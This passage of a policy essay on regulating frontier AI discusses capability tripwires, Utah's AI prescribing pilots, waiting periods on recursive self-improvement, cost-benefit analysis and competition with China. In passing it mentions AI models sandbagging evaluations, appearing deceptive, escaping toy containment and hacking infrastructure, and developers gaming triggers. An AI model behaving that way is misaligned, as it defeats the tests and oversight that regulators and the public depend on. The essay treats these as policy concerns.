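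Officials have to compare the loss from a suspension with the danger it removes. If a model brings the public $12 billion of benefits a year, suspending it for 18 days costs about $590 million. That is worth paying to prevent a $500 billion catastrophe if the suspension cuts the chance of the catastrophe by more than about 0.12 percentage points. But if an attacker can get the same help from Kimi K2.7, suspending Fable hardly cuts the chance at all, even if Fable's abilities are alarming. So officials should test what other models can do before suspending one.

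### When "imminent" comes too late

In ordinary English, an imminent danger is one that is about to happen. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. On a literal reading, those words describe the risk rather than the harm, so the secretary could act as soon as a catastrophic risk exists, even if the harm is years away. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly, since otherwise the word would add almost nothing to the definition. Congress could settle this by saying whether the risk or the harm has to be close.

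The narrow reading might leave enough time to stop an attack that a model carries out itself. If agents are breaking into a power company, stopping them can still prevent most of the damage, provided somebody notices. A biological weapon is different because the model's help may come months before anyone is hurt. If a man learns from a model in January how to grow a dangerous virus and plans to release it in July, a cautious secretary would consider the harm too distant to act in January. By July the secretary could suspend the model, but the man would no longer need it.

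## Rules that tighten or loosen on conditions set in advance

A law could have stopped the man with the virus earlier by basing its restrictions on what a model can do rather than on how soon someone might attack. It would require strong safeguards, from the day of release, on any model that can teach a beginner to grow a dangerous virus. The man would have faced those safeguards in January, without any official having to decide whether an attack planned for July was imminent.

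A conditional rule sets out in advance the conditions under which it will tighten, loosen or end. People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on such a rule. Someone who expects these models next year will think the rule is about to matter a great deal, while someone who thinks they are decades away will expect it to require little more than some testing.

A conditional rule has four parts. For example, a dam's operating manual might require the engineer on duty to open the gates if the gauge shows the water above 90 meters. Water above 90 meters is the trigger, the gauge supplies the measurement, opening the gates is the consequence, and the engineer decides. The rule works because everyone trusts the gauge, but nobody has an equally good way to measure the risks of AI.

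### If-then commitments

The best-known conditional rules for AI are if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay releasing or even developing the model until it does. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, helped develop the idea in 2023 and explained it in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

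Karnofsky calls the capability a "tripwire". In his main example, a model crosses it if it gives a malicious person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer could then offer the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get advice on making such a weapon, and would have to store the weights securely enough that terrorists were highly unlikely to steal them. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't even keep the model.

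Directly measuring whether a model can help beginners build a weapon would mean asking them to build one. Researchers could instead ask beginners to carry out the hardest steps with a harmless substitute, some with the model's help and some without, but that is slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were much easier, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on an easy test probably can't advise a weapon-maker, but a good score doesn't show that it can.

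Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that protections start when tests suggest a dangerous capability is near. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100, the best scores rise by 10 points a month, the developer tests every two months, and better safeguards take three months to build. Scores could rise 20 points before the next test and another 30 while engineers build the safeguards, so the developer should start building them at 50. A buffer that wide will cause some false alarms.

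Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capabilities that might be worth using as preset triggers for tighter rules. He doesn't think such triggers suit every risk. Harms that build up over many small incidents are hard to specify in advance, and governments may do better to watch for them and react.

### What companies did with their thresholds

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework contains a threshold much like Karnofsky's. A model reaches the "high" level in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 could. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. The company sets the threshold and runs most of the tests. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards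 are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

Thresholds of this kind have changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make weapons. A buffer should work this way, with protections applied before there is proof that they are needed. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard those protections had to meet, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might steal the model's weights.

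Companies have relaxed larger promises too. According to the Carnegie Endowment essay, in 2024 Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't keep its safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not, arguing that a unilateral pause would not make the world safer. OpenAI's 2025 revision lets the company reduce its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

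Karnofsky suggested "escape clauses" of this sort for early voluntary commitments, because careful companies might otherwise lose the lead to careless ones. He also warned that voluntary commitments wouldn't stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. An escape clause may be sensible for each company, but if five companies have one, a single careless company can release the other four from their promises. A statute could bind all five, at least within one country. In 2024, Karnofsky thought the methods might be mature enough for regulation in about two years.

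### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has tried conditional rules that loosen as evidence comes in. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can exempt a company from particular regulations for a limited time. In October 2026 the state approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first-time acne prescriptions, as reported by Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Physician review has three stages:

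1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterward.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The stages limit the harm from an early mistake, but they can miss rare problems. If the AI made a dangerous error with one patient in 200, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such error among the first 100 patients, and an 8% chance of seeing none among the first 500. Those chances of missing the error are probably acceptable for acne creams but far too high for a drug that could kill.

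A rule also needs a pass mark, because a count of patients doesn't measure how well the AI did. Utah set pass marks for Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 cases before the prescription goes out and must agree with the AI in more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 afterward and must agree in more than 99% before the pilot moves to monthly samples. An AI that physicians would agree with 97% of the time has about a 13% chance of passing the first stage, but almost no chance of passing the second.

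An earlier pilot with Doctronic shows why pass marks matter. Before it began, the company said its AI matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but at 91% agreement, physicians would disagree with the AI in about 22 of 250 cases, and Legion's rule allows four. The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* cites a *JAMA Health Forum* article that had already called for independent evaluation.

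Utah's officials and its doctors disagreed about who should decide. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it about the Doctronic pilot and recommended suspending it immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot continued. A rule that names the deciding body in advance can prevent confusion about who has the power, but people may still disagree about who should have it.

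The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla's permission to 12 months from the day it offers the AI to customers. It also forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI's output causes. An injured patient can therefore still sue, even while the state loosens a rule that applies before any harm occurs.

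### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, called Project Glasswing, also gave a few users access to a model before many others. Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their model of limited trials, people often thought it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. Glasswing is good evidence that a company will do this. It also gave its partners time to fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

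Unlike Utah's agreement with Legion, Glasswing had no published pass mark. Anthropic wanted better safeguards before it released such a model widely, but it made the release decision itself. If Anthropic and the government had agreed in April on how hard a public version should be to jailbreak, their dispute over Fable in June could have been about a test result rather than whether to trust each other.

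It is harder to set a passing standard for a model's safeguards against hacking than for its acne prescriptions. A physician can judge whether a prescription is right, but a tester who spends a month trying and failing to jailbreak a model learns only that it resisted that tester. A small trial also does more to limit the harm from a bad prescription than from a leaked copy of Mythos.

### Proposals to pace AI development

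Since July 2026, people have proposed conditional rules for the speed of AI development itself. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI improves AI. The signers included senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now.

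AI companies have trouble slowing down individually because each fears its rivals will continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma. In September, the lawmakers who wrote three state AI laws asked the companies to negotiate a joint framework that outsiders could verify, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Dario Amodei called for slower progress that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

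Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would let the government block unacceptably risky training or releases. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a developer couldn't use it to improve the capabilities of the next one. A government agency could extend this wait substantially. Under this wording, the developer could still use the model for safety research immediately.

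Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He opposes a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait, and it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

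In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which favors a much longer slowdown, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. These are middle estimates from a very uncertain model. They suggest that Amodei's wait would provide useful time, though much less than Lifland thinks people need.

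A waiting period is relatively easy to enforce. As Gan points out, a regulator would only need to see which model a company's capability researchers were using. Enforcing a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe would require measuring the risk itself. But a fixed wait ends on schedule even if safety researchers have learned nothing, while a cap makes the developer wait until the risk falls.

OpenAI's leaders prefer a condition based on evidence. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). This condition is closer to what the public cares about than a fixed wait, but it depends on risk assessments, which METR found in its reviews of Anthropic can't yet confidently rule out misalignment. The fixed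 minimum wait Amodei suggests, which an agency could extend, is probably a better starting point.

### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would gain from rules their smaller rivals can't afford. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, but the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

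Fixed costs hurt small companies more. If hosting evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on them, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. But the waiting period would apply only to frontier models that make other frontier models more capable, so a business adapting a small model to read invoices would not have to wait. Sacks's point is a good reason to define the covered models carefully, but a less convincing reason to have no rule. Exempting small models also has a drawback, since safety advocates worry about downloadable models with few safeguards.

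In September Sacks had told the companies to slow down voluntarily if they wanted to. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks objected to suspending antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel", and to an approval process that would replace product liability. Anthropic's training delay shows that a company can slow down alone, but Lifland's estimate suggests that the delay achieves little. Amodei also wants to keep existing liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

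Lorica (2026), another skeptic, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as recursive self-improvement. The same question applies to the waiting period if an engineer uses the new model to fix a bug in the software that trains the next one. Banning all such minor help would be hard to police, but allowing it would leave a large gap in the rule. Lorica accepts short delays for safety testing as a reasonable compromise, but asks who would set the criteria.

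### Sunset clauses and thresholds that move

The simplest condition is a date. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, while a review clause requires someone to reconsider the law but leaves it in force if nobody acts. Expiry dates don't always lead to serious reconsideration. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005, and soon afterward made 14 of them permanent. But it let its 1994 ban on some semi-automatic weapons expire in 2004.

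The effect of a sunset clause depends on which rules apply after expiry. When Nolla's agreement expires, Utah's ordinary prescribing rules apply again unless the state extends it, so the more cautious rules are the default. A safety law's duties disappear when it expires, so its opponents only need to block a vote to renew it. A sunset clause therefore makes most sense for an expensive restriction, such as a long ban, whose supporters should have to justify it again. A review clause suits inexpensive duties such as incident reporting, where losing the rule by accident would do more harm than keeping it too long.

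Compute thresholds need regular review because the same amount of computation produces more capable models each year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, an ability that took 10^26 operations to produce would need only an eighth as many two years later, and a law with its threshold fixed at 10^26 would no longer cover new models trained to that level with less computation. But chips also get cheaper, so more companies train models that exceed a fixed threshold but are no longer unusual.

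Lawmakers could have a formula lower the threshold automatically, or they could let an agency adjust it. Nobody could delay the automatic reductions, but the formula might be wrong. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes for the legislature to make. An agency that can both raise and lower a threshold can correct its mistakes, although companies will lobby it to raise the threshold.

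### When the condition arrives

The table compares four of these arrangements. Two of them leave important parts unsettled.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who measures it | Consequence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's weapons example | A model could guide a novice to a catastrophic weapon | The developer, ideally with outside auditors | Stronger safeguards and security, or no release | The developer, unless a law says otherwise |
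| Utah's agreement with Legion | Physicians agree in over 98%, then over 99%, of cases | Licensed clinicians | Less review | The state's AI office |
| Project Glasswing | No published pass mark | Anthropic and its partners | Wider release | Anthropic |
| Amodei's waiting period | A significantly more capable model | Not settled | A wait of 60 to 90 days or more | A government agency |

A developer can game a trigger by staying just below it. If a waiting period applied only to a model 20% better than the one before, a developer could make ten upgrades of 3% each and end up 34% better without waiting. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through the waiting period. It is harder to stop a developer from choosing weak tests, or a model from deliberately doing badly on them. A rule that loosens after good test results gives the developer a reason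 to make the results look good, so someone without a stake in them should run the tests.

The measurement can also come too late. A 90-day wait that began on July 15, for example, would have ended more than three weeks before METR's review of Anthropic's July models and automated AI research became public. A regulator could avoid this by starting the wait only when the evaluator gets access, or by extending it until the results arrive.

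The most serious weakness is that people may change the rule when the condition is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists triggers for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears deceptive, escapes containment in a toy example or shows "some degree" of independent action. All of these have since happened, and development continued. Nobody had made these commitments, and some of the triggers would have been poor ones. The last, for example, would have delayed ordinary coding assistants. Even so, the example shows how easily people get used to things they once thought would alarm them.

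Changing a rule is sometimes the right response to new evidence. Utah and Doctronic adjusted their pilot's data collection by agreement while the pilot was running, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and that may have been sensible. Changing a rule is riskier when the company it would burden can do so alone, as Anthropic did in the week before it released Claude Opus 4.

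A statute can't stop a future legislature from changing the law, but it can specify which rule applies in the meantime. Under Nolla's agreement, the existing safety protocol stays in force until every party signs a change. A law on frontier models could similarly keep the stricter rule in place until an agency published its reasons for relaxing it. A developer that wanted a threshold moved would then have to ask before its model reached that threshold, or wait for an answer under the stricter rule.

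## The cost of hasty rules against the cost of delay

Even a rule that adjusts to new evidence has costs while it is in force, and so does having no rule. Governments have a standard method for comparing these costs, and economists have measured some of them in other industries.

### How governments do the sum

Since 1981, US presidents have required federal agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations, generally those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The European Commission does a similar impact assessment before it proposes an important law. Congress does not have to make such an estimate when it writes a statute.

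To compare deaths with dollars, American agencies value each death prevented at roughly $10 million. The figure comes from how people treat small risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying on the job, 10,000 of them together receive an extra $10 million for one expected death.

Analysts also discount future harm, counting a dollar of it for less the later it comes. US guidance from 2003, which President Trump ordered agencies to return to in 2025, uses rates of 3% and 7%. At those rates, $100 billion of damage in 30 years counts as $41 billion or $13 billion today, so the choice of rate can decide whether a climate rule passes. The choice matters less for AI if the harm is close, because the same damage in five years counts as $86 billion or $71 billion.

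The larger problem with AI is estimating the probability of a catastrophe. An analyst studying a car safety rule can count last year's crashes, but there is no similar record of AI catastrophes. Raising the assumed probability from 0.1% to 1% makes an AI rule look ten times as valuable, and no data show which figure is right. Leaving catastrophe out of the analysis for lack of data is worse, because that treats its probability as zero.

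Cost assessments can also leave out technology that the final law covers. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that its proposed AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. Legislators added the duties on general-purpose models during later negotiations, without a new assessment of what those duties would cost.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the usual value of a life, $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US economic output per head. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it. This estimate depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, and it applies a value based on tiny risks to a risk that threatens everyone at once. But Jones's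 fuller model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases it considers, even without counting future generations.

### Apps after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts what companies may do with personal data, whether or not they have harmed anyone. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third in 2018, from a peak of 2.8 million, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47%.

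The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. This suggests that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so the missing apps included some that would have succeeded as well as failures. Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in 11 had decided not to launch one they had already developed.

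Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, think Google caused much of the drop. Google announced minimum technical requirements for apps in December 2017 and then carried out the first major cleanup of its store. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost far fewer.

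This objection is serious for the claim about apps that disappeared, but less so for the claim about new ones. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps arriving also fell by half in Apple's store, which Google's cleanup can't explain. But Apple cracked down on apps built from commercial templates at about that time. The GDPR also applies to anyone who handles Europeans' data, wherever they are, so there was no unaffected group of apps to compare with. The law probably discouraged some new apps, but nobody knows how many. The study also leaves out the value of the privacy people gained.

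The GDPR applied to hobbyists as well as to Google, but most frontier AI laws apply only to developers that can afford enormous training runs. The study is therefore better evidence against broad rules on everyone who builds with AI than against a testing duty for five or six companies. Bronwyn Howell raises a similar worry about digital competition law in *Ex Ante Digital Regulation* (2026), arguing that rules imposed before harm occurs may bring short-term gains but harm innovation in the long term.

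### New drugs after 1962

The classic study of a strict rule's cost is economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 analysis of the 1962 amendments to American drug law, which followed thalidomide. Peltzman used prescription sales to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments. Companies had been introducing more than 40 a year, and his model predicted that they would continue at about that rate, but they introduced about 16. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law and found that the loss of new drugs outweighed the savings from keeping useless ones off the market. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

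Economists later pointed out that the decline began before 1962. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require companies to prove that a drug worked. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the United States would have had the same threefold fall without the stricter rules, then the rules roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, which is a large increase but much less than the full sixfold change.

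Peltzman may also have underestimated the benefits. After 1962 the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products it had let onto the market under the old law, and found that roughly 1,000 of them lacked good evidence that they worked. This finding is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's view that the market was already punishing companies for selling useless drugs.

Thomas found in 1990 that the amendments harmed research far more at small drug companies than at large ones, and that the large ones gained sales as competition weakened. This supports the worry about regulatory capture in AI and is a reason to exempt small developers, although an exemption doesn't help a small company that wants to become a large one.

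### AI rules postponed before they applied

Two of the most detailed AI laws haven't been in force long enough for anyone to measure their costs, because legislators put them off.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. But European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards explaining how companies could comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The EU has since moved the start date to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

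Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, aimed to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. It was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators first postponed it to the end of June, then replaced it in May 2026, before any company had to comply with it. The new, narrower law starts on January 1, 2027. It relies mainly on telling people when software has affected a decision about them, and drops the impact assessments the original required.

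Companies that prepared early wasted some of their money, while people rejected by biased software got no protection. Both legislatures wrote detailed duties before anyone had agreed on how to meet them. But both laws were easier to change than critics of early regulation usually expect.

A rule's effect on safety also depends on who has to comply. In a 2025 model by the computer scientists Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, a weak safety requirement on companies that adapt a general-purpose AI model can leave people less safe, because the original developer does less safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models competition and bargaining among these companies in more detail, finds no such effect. A rule on the original developer avoids the problem.

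### Sixty years of leaded gasoline

In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that was making tetraethyl lead, a new additive that helped car engines run smoothly. The manufacturer suspended sales the next spring while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. The committee spent a few months examining 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use over a longer time might cause harm and urged the government to keep studying the additive. Sales resumed, but the government did not do so, and for the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research.

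Better evidence came once Americans began using less lead. New cars needed unleaded fuel from the mid-1970s, and between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the effects of cutting the permitted amount of lead in gasoline by about 90%. For 1986 alone, it estimated costs of about $600 million and benefits of $7.8 billion. Most of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in adults, which was the least certain part of the estimate, but the remaining benefits were still about three times the costs. By the EPA's figures, delaying the rule for a year would have cost the public between $1.3 billion and $7.2 billion, after subtracting what refiners saved.

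The losses over the whole period were much larger. Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or an average of 2.6 each. The estimate is uncertain because they had to infer children's exposure before 1976 from gasoline use, and because blood tests can't show whether lead came from exhaust or paint, but even a fraction of that loss would be very large.

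The committee's 1926 decision was defensible on the evidence it had. The mistake was to wait without making sure that anyone independent was looking for harm. Lead also harmed almost everyone slowly, so it would not have met the "single incident" test that American AI laws use to define a catastrophe.

Opponents of delay pick cases like lead and opponents of regulation pick cases like drugs, but these selected cases don't show how often early warnings turn out to be right. In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms about health or the environment. They judged that only four were false alarms. Most of the others involved real risks or questions scientists had not settled. They were sympathetic to precaution, and someone else might have sorted the cases differently, but the result suggests that people exaggerate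 how common false alarms are.

### Five doublings in 18 months

Lead did not change between 1926 and 1985, so evidence gathered late was still useful. AI models, however, change while legislators debate them. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

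If a law takes 18 months to pass, time horizons double five times in the meantime, which would take them from 27 hours to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Most of the draft SAFE AI Act's measures would then start 18 months after enactment, which allows another five doublings.

This extrapolation could easily be wrong. A model with a time horizon 32 times as long isn't 32 times as dangerous, and software tasks with checkable answers are easier for AI than much other work. The trend may also slow or speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research.

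Fast progress strengthens the case for starting early, but it also makes detailed rules go out of date sooner. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote for home taping. Personal computers made most of it obsolete almost immediately. A legislator who expects five doublings before a law takes effect would do better to let an agency choose the tests than to name them in the statute.

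### The years it takes to build a regulator

An agency needs people who understand the models to use such a power well. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and prepare to regulate competently later. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing suitable legal powers take years. If governments start only when the danger is obvious, they will probably miss the best time to act. An unprepared government is also more likely to regulate badly, which should worry companies as well as safety campaigners.

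Bullock thinks the federal government has to do most of this work, because states have far less expertise and can't run national security projects. For example, Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a safety framework that describes its precautions briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more, but the Commerce Department could set a minimum standard if Congress let it.

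Building capacity costs taxpayers money but hardly delays any models, so it appeals to people with differing views of the risks. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit. They argue that even a 95% chance of wasting the money is acceptable when the other 5% could improve how society handles the most important invention in history.

That goes too far, since the same reasoning would justify any program with a small chance of helping. The case for a program also depends on how much it would help. If a $1 billion program has a 5% chance of working, it has to prevent more than $20 billion in expected losses when it does work, which means cutting the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than two percentage points. The June draft's more modest proposal, to give CAISI $100 million a year, is much easier to justify, because it would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such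 a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points.

Having experts and laboratories doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Bullock acknowledges that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, but thinks a legal framework would be useful if the politics changed. The politics could also get worse, and a capable agency could then pressure companies more effectively.

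### Losing ground to China

Opponents of regulation often say that a hold would do much more harm than the lost sales, because China would catch up. President Trump wrote in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", as quoted in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). If that is right, a few months' delay could be extremely harmful.

Others doubt that there is a single race to win. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that the supposed race with China isn't a race and wouldn't be worth running if it were. In Sweet (2026), *Who’ll win AI race?*, the economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas and thinks all countries share the danger of AI going rogue. China's progress may also depend partly on America's, for instance because Chinese developers can learn from American models. If so, an American hold would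 slow both countries, and the gap between them would shrink by less than the length of the hold.

China also has an extensive framework for regulating AI, according to Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*. China's filing system shows that a country can require checks before release and still compete. But the system deals mostly with content, so it doesn't show that China would hold back a dangerous model.

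Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, compares refusing to regulate AI until China does with refusing to pass the Clean Air Act until China passes one. Americans benefit from cleaner air whatever China does, and they would also benefit from a rule that stopped AI from attacking American computers. Sunstein accepts that such a rule could backfire if it also delayed models that defend against these attacks. The comparison works well for testing and security requirements, but less well for rules meant to slow the most advanced models everywhere, because a catastrophe that began in China could still reach the United States.

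The benefit of such rules depends on who else follows them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. Each gains by arriving first but bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan again uses the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario, which has a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set how much computing power each developer could use to make models more capable, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

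If only one developer slows down, the others slow down only partly, and risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. An American law would bind all American developers but not their Chinese rivals. The difference between one company's restraint and a common rule is more informative than Gan's percentages, which depend on the scenario.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that two rival companies race indefinitely if the risk of a shared disaster is low, but that even a selfish company has no reason to race forever if the risk is high enough. Holding back is harder to sustain when each company can hide its progress until it releases a product. If governments behave similarly, rules that reveal what developers have built could make an agreement with China easier, but a government convinced that the risk is low will see no reason to sign one.

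Developers may also move to countries with weaker rules, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A law that applies to every model sold in a country, wherever the developer trained it, reduces the incentive to move. But international agreements take a long time to negotiate and leave countries with less room to experiment.

### Conflicting state laws

The Trump administration also sees a patchwork of state laws as a drawback of regulating early. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and proposed limiting some federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order can't override state law by itself, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to do that. In March 2026, it asked Congress for a light national law that would displace state laws.

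Companies face a patchwork of state AI rules in some areas. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills in recent years, and a business that uses AI to hire in 20 states may have to check 20 sets of rules. The patchwork argument is much weaker for frontier models, because state laws on those models impose the same core duties. Where the laws differ, as on audits and reporting deadlines, a developer can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest.

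Preemption also has drawbacks. The three-year override in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft covered state laws "specifically regulating" AI development. No earlier preemption law used that phrase, and Bullock expects courts to read it as covering more than the three state frontier laws. Bullock would accept Congress replacing only those three laws with equivalent federal duties, but thought the draft as written would do more harm than good. Three years is ten doublings at METR's current rate, so if the federal rules turned out to be too weak, AI would advance a great deal before states could add to them.

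Congress may not pass either kind of law soon. Londono reports an appetite for strict AI rules in the new Congress, but any bill would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light rules. Companies are therefore likely to face either a patchwork of rules in 2027 or a longer debate about one.

### A break-even sum

When agencies can't estimate a rule's benefits, they sometimes work out how large the benefits would have to be to cover the costs. The US Department of Homeland Security has done this for rules against terrorism. The method also suits AI rules, because it doesn't require knowing the chance of a catastrophe.

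A hold on a new model is worth its cost if

*reduction in the chance of catastrophe > cost of the hold ÷ loss from the catastrophe*

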